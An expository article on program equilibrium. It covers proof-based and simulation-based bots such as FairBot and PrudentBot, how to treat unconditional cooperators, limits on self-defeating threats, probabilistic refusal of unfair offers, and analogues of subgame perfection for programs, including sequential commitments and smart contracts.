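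Both programs still cooperate with the proof-based FairBot when θ is 0.96, but they are not compatible with each other. A compatible set can therefore contain FairBot and either program, but not all three. So even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is no unique largest set of cooperators for a player to join.

A player who can only run the opponent's program faces a similar problem. Suppose we modify the ε-grounded FairBot so that, unless it cooperates outright, it first runs the opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates there. If the opponent defects there, the program runs the opponent against itself and copies the result, as before. When two copies meet, each cooperates with a probability x that satisfies

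x = ε + (1 − ε)²x,

which gives x = 1/(2 − ε), or about 51 per cent if ε is 0.05. Each copy sometimes cooperates outright with DefectBot and so fails the other's test, and the resulting defection passes up the chain of simulations. Lowering ε makes these failures rarer but the chain longer, so x stays near one half. Running the test three times, and defecting only if the opponent cooperates every time, raises x above 99 per cent.

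The test against DefectBot may also check the wrong thing. Oesterheld and Filan agreed that a player wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player's own program defected. For example, a FairBot could be modified to cooperate with DefectBot's exact text. PrudentBot and this modified FairBot defect against each other, so both players get 1. With an ordinary FairBot in PrudentBot's place, both programs would have cooperated and both players would have got 3.

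Filan suggested a more direct test, in which a program defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". This program exploits CooperateBot, but Oesterheld suspected that it would run into logical difficulties, and it does if it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proved that the program cooperates with some opponent, it would also prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates", because the premise would be provably false. The program would find that proof and defect, contradicting the original proof. So Peano arithmetic never proves that this program cooperates with anyone, and FairBot always defects against it.

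### An unconditional cooperator may be a test

Exploiting CooperateBot yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and a player who faces only CooperateBot gains nothing by giving up the extra 1. Barasz and colleagues quote Ken Binmore's argument that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play.

They also warn against thinking of CooperateBot as a trusting person. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it corresponds to CooperateBot. Nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Filan made a similar point about water bottles. Most things around us are not strategic, and treating them all as possible partners would leave us much worse off.

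Oesterheld agreed that there is no reason to cooperate with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it. But if a strategic author wrote the opponent's program, its unconditional cooperation may be part of a larger plan. He described an author who chooses at random from a hierarchy of programs, in which B₀ is CooperateBot and each later program Bₙ cooperates if and only if its opponent cooperates with Bₙ₋₁. A player who meets B₀ knows that it will cooperate, but the author might have submitted B₁, which defects against any program that defects against B₀.

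To see whether the plan works, suppose that the author submits Bₙ with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Cooperating with Bₙ costs the other player 1 if the author submitted Bₙ, but gains 3 if the author submitted the next program in the hierarchy. The next program is 1 − ε times as likely, so the expected gain from cooperating with Bₙ is

ε(1 − ε)ⁿ[3(1 − ε) − 1] = ε(1 − ε)ⁿ(2 − 3ε).

This is positive for every n if ε is below 2/3, the same limit as for the ε-grounded FairBot. The best response is therefore to cooperate with every program in the hierarchy, including CooperateBot. The proof-based FairBot does this and gets a payoff of 3. With ε = 0.05, a program that defects only against CooperateBot averages about 2.91.

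PrudentBot does much worse, averaging 1.15, the same as DefectBot would get. It defects against CooperateBot, so B₁ defects against it. PrudentBot cannot prove that B₁ cooperates, so it defects against B₁, which makes B₂ defect against PrudentBot, and so on up the hierarchy.

### Beliefs about the opponent

The argument over CooperateBot is therefore mostly about who is likely to submit it. Suppose that the opponent is CooperateBot with probability a and the tester B₁ with probability b, and that FairBot and PrudentBot do equally well against every other opponent. PrudentBot gets 1 more than FairBot against CooperateBot and 2 less against B₁, so PrudentBot is the better choice if and only if a is more than twice b.

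Nash equilibrium does not determine whether a program should exploit unconditional cooperators. Two FairBots are in equilibrium and so are two PrudentBots, and neither program meets CooperateBot or B₁ as long as both players keep to the equilibrium. Allowing for small mistakes does not resolve the question either, because the answer depends on which mistakes are likely.

In an actual tournament, Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit unconditional cooperators. He guessed that perhaps 30 per cent of the entries would not do anything useful, and that very few would contain sophisticated tests. He would be more careful if he knew that the opponent's author had published on program equilibrium. Filan considered having the program first check whether a strategic author wrote its opponent. But two programs might reach different results, and the extra code would make it harder for proof-based opponents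 to prove that the program cooperates.

Oesterheld compared FairBot's leniency to that of tit for tat, which most people consider reasonable although it cooperates forever with an unconditional cooperator. But a player in a repeated game can defect once and see how the opponent responds. In a program game, each program acts only once, so it has to work out how the opponent would have responded to an action it does not take.

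Requiring cooperation with other cooperators also assumes that opponents cooperate in a way the program can recognise. Critch and colleagues note that DupocBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify. It may defect against an opponent that always cooperates if that opponent's code is too tangled to verify. For a proof-based program, the requirement therefore favours authors who write clear code, and a player who expects to meet large neural networks has little reason to rely on it.

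### More than one way to cooperate

Oesterheld finds his compatibility results reassuring, which is justified for the Prisoner's Dilemma. All four of his flexible programs are designed to reach the same outcome there, because the game has only one obvious way to cooperate. But Barasz and colleagues remark that in other games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot face a coordination or bargaining problem that their design does nothing to solve.

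This can happen even when the players have no conflict of interest. Suppose that there are two ways to cooperate, A and B. Each player gets 3 if they both choose the same one, but nothing if one chooses A and the other B. They can also defect, and each gets 1 if both do. Player 1 submits a program that plays A if it can prove that the opponent plays A, otherwise plays B if it can prove that the opponent plays B, and otherwise defects. Player 2's program is the same except that it looks for a proof of B first. Both programs accept either way of cooperating, and each cooperates with copies of itself if the limit on proof length is high enough.

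Yet the two programs defect against each other if they have the same limit and their proof system treats A and B symmetrically. Exchanging A and B turns each program into the other, so by the argument of Duclaux and colleagues it must also exchange their actions. If player 1's program plays A, then player 2's plays B, and if player 1's plays B, then player 2's plays A. But player 1's program plays A only after proving that its opponent plays A, and B only after proving that its opponent plays B. Both cases are impossible, so both programs defect. Each player gets 1 instead of 3 because the programs list the same two options in a different order.

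Simulation does only slightly better. Suppose two ε-grounded programs copy their opponent except when they act without simulating, in which case one plays A and the other plays B. Their actions match about half the time, and each player averages about 1.5. The players could avoid this by agreeing on an order beforehand, but agreeing would be harder if A favoured one player and B the other.

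## Ruling out threats that hurt the player who carries them out

In the Harm game, threatening Defect protects mutual cooperation just as well as threatening Harm, but carrying out Harm is worse for the punisher. Against an opponent that defects, the punisher gets 1 from Defect, 0 from Cooperate and −1 from Harm. Choosing Harm instead of Defect lowers the deviator's payoff by 3 and the punisher's own payoff by 2.

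A threat is self-defeating if carrying it out leaves the punisher worse off than another available response would. Threatening to play Harm is always self-defeating, because Defect gives the punisher a payoff 2 higher whatever the opponent does. The problem does not show up in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, where the harshest punishment is also the punisher's best action.

In the proofs of the folk theorem, the choice of punishment doesn't depend on the punisher's payoff. Tennenholtz's programs hold a deviator to its minimax value. In the two-player theorem of Bastianello and Ismail, each player answers a deviation with whichever action is worst for the deviator. In the Harm game, both constructions punish a deviator by playing Harm.

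A ban on threats that hurt the player who carries them out must apply only to punishments. A program that cooperates with a cooperator gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting, so requiring best responses to every opponent would also rule out cooperation.

### Three limits on punishment

Under Nash reversion, an idea from repeated games, a player punishes a deviation only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the base game. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) states the corresponding folk theorem: if a Nash equilibrium of the base game pays the two players e₁ and e₂, they can sustain average payoffs above e₁ and e₂, as long as the game is likely enough to continue after each round. They threaten to play that equilibrium forever after a deviation. The threat is credible because neither player could gain by abandoning the equilibrium alone.

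In the Harm game, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so Nash reversion has the same effect as forbidding Harm as a punishment. The lowest equilibrium payoff rises from −2 to 1, and the Harm equilibrium disappears, along with a deal in which player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates. That deal gives the players 4 and 0, and player 2 would accept it only because refusing would bring Harm and a payoff of −2. The remaining payoffs are exactly those that the Prisoner's Dilemma allows without Harm. The bargain with payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8 is still possible, since both players get more than 1.

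Nash reversion is less restrictive when the base game has several equilibria, because players can threaten the one that is worst for the deviator. In the pirates game, all three pirates hiring lawyers is a Nash equilibrium. Each gets 9, and a pirate who backs out alone changes nothing. Copy-checking programs can use this equilibrium as a threat to sustain the even split, which gives each pirate 10.

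This threat hurts the player who carries it out, even though it is a Nash reversion. If pirate 1 submits DefectBot and the others hire lawyers, pirate 2 gets 9, but would get 14 by also defecting. Hiring a lawyer is a best response only if at least two pirates hire one anyway or nothing better is available. Here, pirate 1's program has not hired one. In a repeated game, a player who deviates can still play its part in the equilibrium in later rounds, but a program that deviates acts only once.

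Under a stricter condition, a player may change its behaviour in response to a deviation only if it then gets at least as much as from the agreed outcome. Otherwise, the reasoning goes, the player would rather overlook the deviation and return to the agreement.

This condition rules out mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player deviates by submitting DefectBot, the other can get at most 1, which is less than the 3 they got under the agreement, so the condition forbids any punishment. The partner has to go on cooperating, and the deviator gets 4 instead of 3. Combined with Nash reversion, the condition leaves only outcomes in which each player gets 1.

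Without Nash reversion, the condition is also strangely lenient towards bad agreements. A player gets −1.5 in the Harm equilibrium but −1 from harming a defector, so the condition allows that punishment. The equilibrium survives if the programs can predict how a deviator will act, because they can use Harm less often against a deviator who also plays Harm. The agreed outcome is therefore a poor benchmark, because the condition permits more punishments when the agreement is worse.

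Another possibility is to limit the size of the punishment to what deterrence needs. Suppose that a player gains g by deviating if nobody punishes it, and ends up ℓ below its agreed payoff if somebody does. Punishing with probability r deters it when

r ≥ g / (g + ℓ).

For mutual cooperation, g is 1. Punishing with Defect leaves a defector with 1 instead of 3, so ℓ is 2 and a one-third chance of Defect is enough. Punishing with Harm leaves a defector with −2, so ℓ is 5 and a one-sixth chance of Harm is enough. In both cases the program can cooperate the rest of the time.

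Proportionality alone changes the programs but eliminates no outcomes, since players can scale any excessive threat down to the level that just deters. Even the Harm equilibrium survives if the programs play Harm against DefectBot five sixths of the time and Defect otherwise, which gives DefectBot an average payoff of exactly −1.5.

The mildest deterrent can also be worse for the punisher than a harsher one. Against a defector, a program that defects only a third of the time averages 1/3, while one that always defects gets 1. Proportionality here requires the punisher to accept a lower payoff so that the deviator gets a higher one.

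Mild punishment is easier to justify when the players have to bear it. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) looks for the least severe punishment that still ensures an equilibrium when players can leave their partners. Threatening punishment is less useful against someone who can leave, and milder deterrence gives the players a better equilibrium. In a program game without errors, by contrast, nobody carries out a punishment in equilibrium.

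### Why commitment makes harsh threats free

The main objection to all three limits is that a player can have good reason to commit to such a threat in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considers threats of mutual harm, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents. Once such a threat has failed, the person who made it has no reason to carry it out. But they do have a reason to bind themselves to it beforehand, because the threat works only if the other side believes it, and people are less likely to provoke a punishment the more certain it is.

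In ordinary life, it is hard to make such a commitment and prove it to the other side. Schelling discusses ways to do this, such as staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the matter to an agent who does not bear the costs. Submitting a program solves both problems by assumption, because the program runs as written even if its author no longer wants it to, and the opponent can read it.

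Schelling adds that no threat is too large to deter, unless its size makes it hard to believe. That exception doesn't apply when the code is readable. A ban on self-defeating threats considers the punisher's payoff at the time of punishment, but the player makes its only decision earlier, when it submits its program. Choosing a program that threatens Harm rather than Defect doesn't lower the player's payoff if both players cooperate, since each gets 3 in the Harm game either way.

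The objection assumes that nobody can intervene before the programs act. Schelling points out that once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment. Replacing Harm with Defect against a defector would raise the punisher's payoff by 2 and the deviator's by 3. If the players could stop the programs and renegotiate, a deviator might expect them to do so and fear Harm no more than Defect. The standard program game does not allow this, so the objection still applies to it.

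### Programs that misread an honest partner

A better reason for moderation is that threats sometimes go wrong. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observes that an excessive promise hurts the person who made it when it succeeds, because they have to keep it, whereas an excessive threat does so when it fails or is carried out by accident, as when a watchdog bites someone who was not trespassing.

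He works this out in a small model. The threatener gets 1 if the other side complies. If the other side disobeys, the threatener gets 0 without punishing and −Y if it punishes. The other side gets 0 by complying, 1 by disobeying unpunished and −X if punished, so a punishment probability r deters it when r exceeds 1/(1 + X). This is the same formula as above, with g = 1 and ℓ = X. Now suppose that, for unrelated reasons, even an adequate threat fails with probability P. The threatener's average payoff is

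(1 − P) − PrY,

which falls as r rises. The best threat is therefore the smallest one that deters. If P is 0.1 and X is 5, a threat of certain punishment is worth making only if Y is below 9. A threat just above the minimum probability of 1/6 is worth making if Y is below about 54.

Programs can go wrong by misreading their opponents. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, study players who have only a chance of understanding an opponent's intentions. They prove a result much like the folk theorem for repeated games, even when this source of information is weak. Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent may have submitted. If a cooperator and a defector produce the same distribution, a program cannot punish the defector without also punishing the cooperator.

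Suppose that two players in the Harm game submit programs that cooperate with each other, but each program independently mistakes its partner for a deviator 5 per cent of the time. If the programs punish with Harm, each player averages

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−3) + 0.05 × (−1) = 2.65.

The first two terms come from the partner's action and the last from the player's own mistaken use of Harm. If the programs punish with Defect instead, each player averages

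0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.90.

Punishing with Defect still deters deviation. Even if the programs also mistake a deviator for a partner 5 per cent of the time, DefectBot gets only 1.15. If both kinds of error occur at the same rate, keeping to the agreement is better than submitting DefectBot until that rate reaches 40 per cent. With Harm as the punishment, the limit is about 38 per cent, because a player who keeps to the agreement sometimes loses payoff by mistakenly harming an honest partner.

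A cautious designer should therefore prefer Defect to Harm, partly out of self-interest. A player who replaces Harm with Defect in its own program gains 0.10 on average, and its partner gains 0.15. But this assumes that the partner's program responds to the edited program as it did to the original, which a copy-checking program does not. The argument works best for players who choose a program text together, or whose programs respond only to whether the other program cooperates.

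It does not extend to proportionality. At the same error rate, the programs could deter defection by responding to an apparent deviation with Defect only about 36 per cent of the time. If both did this, each player would average about 2.96. But a player who softens only its own program loses about 0.03, because it defects by mistake less often, and the entire benefit goes to its partner. Two players might agree to be this lenient, but neither has a selfish reason to do it alone.

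The argument also fails when a player can get a better deal by making a harsher threat. Suppose player 1 insists on always defecting while player 2 always cooperates, and threatens Harm if player 2 refuses. If the error rate is 5 per cent and player 2's program defects when it misreads, player 1 averages 3.75. If player 1 threatens only Defect, it has to cooperate about 35 per cent of the time to keep player 2 from switching to DefectBot, and averages about 3.52. Harm remains the more profitable threat until the error rate reaches about 17 per cent.

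Errors therefore discourage Harm where Defect would achieve the same thing, but not where Harm makes extortion possible. Nash reversion forbids both uses, so it needs further justification in the second case. Player 2 would want such a rule, but player 1 would not.

Schelling also warns that his conclusion holds only if large and small threats fail equally often. If opponents differ in how much they fear punishment, a larger threat deters more of them. A designer who does not know the other player's payoffs may then reasonably threaten more than the calculated minimum.

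### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

A ban on self-defeating threats protects players from extortion in the Harm game, but in other games it takes away a player's only defence. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Refusing an offer of 4 dollars costs the responder 4 dollars, so a threat to refuse it is self-defeating. A responder who could not make such threats would have to accept any positive offer, and the proposer could keep almost everything.

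At the other extreme, a program could refuse every offer below 5. That makes unfair offers pointless but throws away all 10 dollars whenever somebody makes one. Refusing some of the time deters them at a lower cost. If the proposer offers 4, it keeps 6 when the responder accepts. Suppose the responder accepts with probability a. The proposer then averages 6a, which is below the 5 it would get from an even split if

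a < 5/6.

The responder should therefore accept with a probability just under 5/6. This is Schelling's smallest effective threat again. Compared with the even split, the proposer gains 1 if its demand succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, so the minimum probability of refusal is 1/6. An offer of 1 leaves the proposer with 9, so the responder can accept it with a probability just under 5/9.

When the proposer offers 4, this rule gives the responder about 3.33 on average, whereas always refusing gives the responder nothing. Accepting with probability 0.4 would also deter the proposer, but it would waste much more money. Of the rules that remove the incentive to offer 4, accepting just under five sixths of the time wastes the least.

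The same calculation works in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each driver gets −100 if they crash, while a driver who goes straight as the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets −1. If a fair coin decided who swerves, each driver would average 2. Against someone committed to going straight, a driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, slightly less than with the coin. The other averages −3.97, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from a certain crash.

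People disagree about whether such a policy would stop threats. Its supporters argue that nobody profits from making an unfair demand against it, so players who can read the policy have no reason to make one. If a player commits to an unfair demand anyway, the responder follows the same policy and still accepts most of the time. Two players who honestly disagree about fairness can also reach a deal more often than if each insisted on its own standard.

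Critics reply that the proposer can be equally stubborn. Suppose its program always offers 4, whatever the responder's program is. The responder then gets 4 by always accepting and only about 3.33 by refusing one time in six. It is an equilibrium for the proposer to always offer 4 and the responder to accept only offers of 4 or more. It is also an equilibrium for the proposer to offer 5 and the responder to follow the probabilistic rule. Each player would like to be the one whose program does not adapt, and the calculation of 5/6 doesn't show why that should be the responder. Responders might have an advantage if many possible targets of threats adopted the same policy, but proposers could have advantages too.

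The policy also requires a standard of fairness and knowledge of the other player's payoffs. A responder that keeps meeting proposers with a different standard could lower its own to avoid repeated losses. But if proposers know this, they can profit by persisting with unfair offers. If the responder never adjusts, it loses a sixth of the money on average each time a proposer honestly believes that 4 is fair, and more when the disagreement is larger.

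It is also hard to decide what counts as a threat. A driver should always swerve to avoid a boulder, because refusing to swerve cannot influence a boulder. This gives other drivers a reason to appear just as unable to respond, or to send a representative who has no authority to negotiate. Supporters answer that the policy should apply whenever someone chose the opponent's behaviour to extract a concession. But a program that always offers 4 has the same text whether its author expected the responder to give in or thought 4 was fair.

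## Analogues of subgame perfection

Game theorists usually require *subgame perfection* to rule out threats that nobody would want to carry out. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give a small example. Player 2 has a coin and either keeps it or gives it to player 1. Player 1 then decides whether to trigger nuclear annihilation, which is the worst outcome for both. If player 1 doesn't, whoever has the coin gets 1 and the other gets 0.

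Suppose player 1 plans to trigger annihilation unless it gets the coin, and player 2 hands the coin over. This is a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 prefers losing the coin to annihilation. But if player 2 kept the coin, player 1 would not carry out the plan, because it prefers getting 0 to destroying them both. A *subgame* is the part of a game that starts at a decision like this one and includes everything that could follow. Selten proposed in 1965 that the players' plans should form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. In the coin game, this requirement leaves only the outcome in which player 2 keeps the coin.

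If the players move in turn and see all earlier moves, we can work backwards from the last decisions, choosing the best move at each point. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) proves that in finite games this procedure finds exactly the subgame perfect equilibria. In a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum in whole percentages and the other may refuse, any division can result from a Nash equilibrium, but the tutorial shows that the proposer keeps at least 99 per cent in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

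### Why program games have only one subgame

In a program game, the players submit their programs simultaneously and make no further decisions. We could describe this as player 1 choosing first and player 2 choosing without seeing player 1's program. A subgame can start only where the player about to move knows exactly what has happened so far, as the definition in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) makes explicit. Player 2 does not know which program player 1 chose, so the only subgame is the whole game. In such games every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, as the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) notes, so subgame perfection does not rule out even the Harm equilibrium.

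Subgame perfection does not appear to have a published definition specific to program games. To adapt the idea, we have to decide which choices must be rational besides the player's choice of program. These could be the choices a program makes when it reads its opponent's program, or the choices made in every simulated run.

### Best responses to every program

The most direct adaptation of subgame perfection treats the output of a program p as a new decision. For every opponent program q, it requires the output p(q) to be a best response to q(p) in the base game.

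In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Harm game, defecting is the only best response to any output, so a program that meets the condition must defect against every opponent, including copies of itself. In any base game, two programs that meet the condition play a Nash equilibrium of that game, which the players could have done without programs.

In some games, no deterministic program can meet the condition. Suppose each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the two sides match. Player 2 can submit a program that runs player 1's program and shows the opposite side. Player 1's program then either never halts or fails to match.

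The condition is flawed because it takes the opponent's output as given, when a different program might have changed that output. Landis and Schwartzbach describe the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Retaliating would then be pointless, but the prospect of retaliation may deter the strike. A program game models the prime minister's decision about what to write, whereas the condition applies to the commander's decision after the strike.

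### Best responses to strangers

A weaker condition requires a program to best respond to every program except the expected opponent. If the players expect the pair p and q, then p(r) must be a best response to r(p) for every program r other than q, and q(r) must be a best response to r(q) for every r other than p. The rationale is that a player can bind itself to an agreement with the expected opponent but has no agreement with any other program, so against those its program should do as well as it can.

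CliqueBot passes this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it defects against every stranger. In the Harm game, the programs must defect against every stranger, so a deviator can get 1 and the Harm equilibrium disappears.

Unfortunately, the condition also requires a program to defect against every cooperator whose code differs from what the player expects. All four of the flexible programs that Oesterheld tested fail this condition, since each cooperates with the other three and a player can expect only one of them.

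Suppose a program must defect against strangers and must treat programs that behave identically in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these two requirements leave only mutual defection, however the programs are designed. Let q′ be a program with different text from q that treats every opponent exactly as q does. The second requirement gives p(q′) = p(q). But q′ is a stranger, so p must defect against it, and therefore against q. By the same argument, q must defect against p.

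In Chicken, no equilibrium meets the condition, even if the programs may compare texts. Suppose both drivers get 0 if both swerve, and the other payoffs are as before. Either driver can deviate to a program that always goes straight. The other program must respond optimally by swerving, so the deviator gets 5. An equilibrium would therefore have to give both drivers at least 5, which no outcome does.

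Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, suggest a milder requirement for games in which two players move in turn. They argue that an irrational response is a problem only if the other player could gain by provoking it, assuming the responder then acted rationally instead. They call an equilibrium *threat-free* if neither player could gain this way. In a program game, we could reject an equilibrium if some player would gain by submitting an unexpected program, assuming the opponent then gave its best response instead of following its own program.

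FairBot passes this milder test. It would do better to exploit CooperateBot, but its failure to do so gives nobody a reason to submit CooperateBot. Any deviator who met a best response would get at most 1, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation backed by Harm also passes, because a deviator would still be worse off if the opponent replaced Harm with Defect. The Harm equilibrium fails, since a deviator would then get 1 instead of −1.5.

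In the Harm game, the milder test therefore keeps the same payoffs as Nash reversion without excluding robust cooperators. But it still rejects every equilibrium in Chicken, and it assumes that a player might abandon its program after seeing the opponent's, which the rules of a program game forbid.

### Rewarding players for punishing

Simulation-based programs with shared randomness correspond to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. This game has a subgame after every possible record of play, so we can require subgame perfection. Cooper and colleagues require only a Nash equilibrium. Their results do not depend on what the programs do after records that never occur. The strategies in their proof hold a deviator to its minimax value for the rest of the game.

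*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) points out that such punishments can be empty threats, because they may hurt the players who carry them out. Permanent Harm is not subgame perfect, since the punisher would do better to defect.

The usual remedy is to make the punishment temporary and give the punishers a higher payoff afterward. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin used this idea in 1986 to prove a folk theorem for subgame perfect equilibria. With two players, both can punish for a limited time and then return to their agreement. If either refuses to punish, the punishment starts again.

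Suppose that two programs in the Harm game normally cooperate. If either departs, both play Harm in the next round and then resume cooperation. If either fails to play Harm when it should, both play Harm again in the following round. To check that these strategies are subgame perfect, we need only consider one departure at a time. Apt and Simon give this rule for finite games, and it also holds here because distant rounds matter less and less.

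- A player who defects instead of cooperating gains 1 now. If there is another round, it gets −4 in that round instead of 3, an expected loss of 7(1 − ε).
- A player who defects when it should play Harm gets −2 instead of −4, a gain of 2. It then faces another round of Harm, which again costs 7(1 − ε) on average.

Neither deviation increases a player's payoff if 2 ≤ 7(1 − ε), that is, if ε ≤ 5/7. The threat to play Harm is now credible because playing it leads back to cooperation.

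The same method supports the Harm equilibrium. Suppose the programs use a shared random number to choose whether both play Harm or both play Defect, each with probability 1/2, so that their average payoff is −1.5. After any deviation, both play Harm in the next round and then return to the random choice. A player who defects when it should play Harm gains 2, but lowers its expected payoff in the next round from −1.5 to −4. The expected loss is 2.5(1 − ε), so defecting does not raise the player's total expected payoff if ε is at most 1/5.

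Subgame perfection in the repeated game therefore changes how players punish each other much more than which payoffs they can achieve. With two players, every feasible payoff pair that gives each player more than its minimax value can still be achieved in a subgame perfect equilibrium if ε is small enough. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin needed a further condition that ensures players can reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator.

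Temporary punishment still has a practical advantage if programs make errors. Suppose that two programs would cooperate if there were no errors, that each action in their shared record has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that ε is 0.05. If any error leads to permanent punishment, they punish each other in the real round about 27 per cent of the time. With one-round punishments, this falls to about 2 per cent.

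It is less clear why every simulated run should be rational. Cooper and colleagues note that a program cannot detect whether a run is simulated, which is a reason to judge all runs by the same standard. But the reward for punishing comes in later rounds, and the run that determines the real action has no later round. Punishing makes sense in a run only because that run may be a simulation that influences later ones. If we judged each run only by the payoff in its own round, it would always have to defect, just as when programs had to give a best response to every opponent. The repeated-game version instead uses the player's average payoff over the remaining rounds.

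### Players with limited computing power

Halpern and colleagues adapt subgame perfection to players that are programs. The programs play a repeated game and can remember earlier computations, but they observe only each other's actions, not each other's source code. Their running time must be polynomial in the size of the problem.

Their *computational subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium* requires each player's strategy to be approximately optimal after every history, compared with other polynomial-time strategies. This must hold whatever the programs have stored in memory. (The ε here is the gain from deviating that the definition tolerates.)

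Requiring optimal play after every history is demanding. Gradwohl and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 chooses a secret number and publishes a scrambled version, and player 2 wins by naming the secret. If unscrambling is too hard for any polynomial-time program, player 2 can do little better on average than guess at random. But for any particular scrambled number, some program has the right answer built in. Guessing is therefore suboptimal after every history, even though nobody knows how to find the better program.

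Halpern and colleagues face this difficulty because their punishers use encryption to coordinate. They solve it by changing the keys often, so that a program with one key built in gains little. They also limit the length of punishments, to give players a reason to carry them out. Their definition, with approximate best responses and a limit on running time, could serve as a model for the simulated repeated game. In a program game, however, programs can also read each other's code, including any key stored in it.

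### Submitting programs in sequence

If player 1 submits a program and player 2 reads it before choosing its own, each program player 1 could submit leads to a separate subgame. The standard definition of subgame perfection then applies unchanged, and the players are the only rational decision-makers.

A very simple program also works when the players move in sequence. Oesterheld told Filan that player 1 could submit a program that runs player 2's program and copies its action, though the programs would loop forever if both players did this. Player 2's best response is then a program that always cooperates, and both players get 3.

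But player 1 can do better by submitting a program that cooperates with probability just over 1/3 if player 2 submits CooperateBot, and otherwise defects. Player 2 then gets slightly more than 1 by submitting CooperateBot and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so it submits CooperateBot. As the probability of cooperation approaches 1/3, player 1's payoff approaches 3.67, the most it can get while player 2 gets at least 1. Every subgame perfect equilibrium therefore gives player 1 about 3.67 and player 2 exactly 1.

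In the Harm game, player 1 can even impose the deal that gives it 4 and player 2 nothing, by submitting a program that defects against CooperateBot and harms every other program. Subgame perfection does not rule out this threat, because player 1 commits to it before player 2's subgame begins and cannot withdraw it later.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) develops a general model of this kind for smart contracts. The players deploy contracts in a fixed order before the base game starts, and each contract rules out some of its owner's later moves. A single contract gives its owner, the leader, the same advantage as the firm that commits before its rival in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model. If the other player also has a contract, the leader can make its commitment depend on that contract, as in the examples above. Going first is never a disadvantage,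 because the leader can deploy an empty contract. In the coin game, a contract that triggers annihilation unless player 1 gets the coin reverses the outcome by making player 2 hand the coin over.

Copy-checking is also less fragile when players move in sequence. Landis and Schwartzbach note that a contract can require one exact text from the other player, without determining whether a different contract would behave the same way. The second player can read the required text in the first contract and submit it, so the players don't need to write matching programs independently.

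Finding the equilibrium can be much harder than describing it. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an efficient algorithm for the case with two contracts and a base game in which players see all earlier moves. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Real players may therefore be unable to reason backwards through a long series of commitments.

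The advantage of going first also gives players a reason to race, and subgame perfection does not determine who wins. Landis and Schwartzbach propose a test of the base game rather than the programs. A game is *Stackelberg resilient* if adding commitments, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They compare two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute a delivery that did arrive and so lose a deposit. The other system is resilient. The designer of a base game can therefore sometimes prevent extortion without restricting what programs the players may submit.

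### Base games with several stages

The base game may have subgames even if the players submit their programs simultaneously. In the coin game, player 1 can submit a program that triggers annihilation unless player 1 gets the coin, and player 2 can submit a program that hands over the coin. These programs form a program equilibrium, although player 1's threat is not credible in the base game.

One could require programs to respond to programs they do not recognize by playing a subgame perfect equilibrium of the base game. This requirement extends Nash reversion to games with several stages. It rules out the extortion in the coin game, because player 1's program can no longer trigger annihilation when player 2 submits a program that keeps the coin.

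An analogue of subgame perfection can still permit a great deal of cooperation. In Apt and Simon's six-move centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and they get 6 and 5 if both continue to the end. But in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, player 1 stops at once, and they get 1 and 0. Copy-checking programs can continue to the end with each other and stop at the first opportunity against any other program. If player 2 submits a different program, it gets 0, and if player 1 does so, it gets at most 1. The players can therefore reach 6 and 5 by threatening only to play the subgame perfect equilibrium of the original game.

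Stopping at once is not always the best response to a stranger, because player 1 would get 6 by continuing to the end against a program that always continues. The fallback is rational only if the stranger is also expected to play the ordinary equilibrium from then on, and the stranger's code may show that it will not.

Threats of this kind can also hurt people outside the agreement. Landis and Schwartzbach describe an earlier analysis in which blockchain users commit to contracts under which the first of them gets a transaction processed for free and the others enter a lottery for the remaining space. The users mostly threaten to return to the ordinary subgame perfect equilibrium. They all benefit, at the expense of the miner who would otherwise have collected their fees.

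## Requiring efficient outcomes and coping with incompatible demands

Almost every requirement so far allows mutual defection, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The direct remedy is to select equilibria by their outcomes. The simplest such rule keeps only the program equilibria whose outcomes are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other outcome gives one player more without giving another less.

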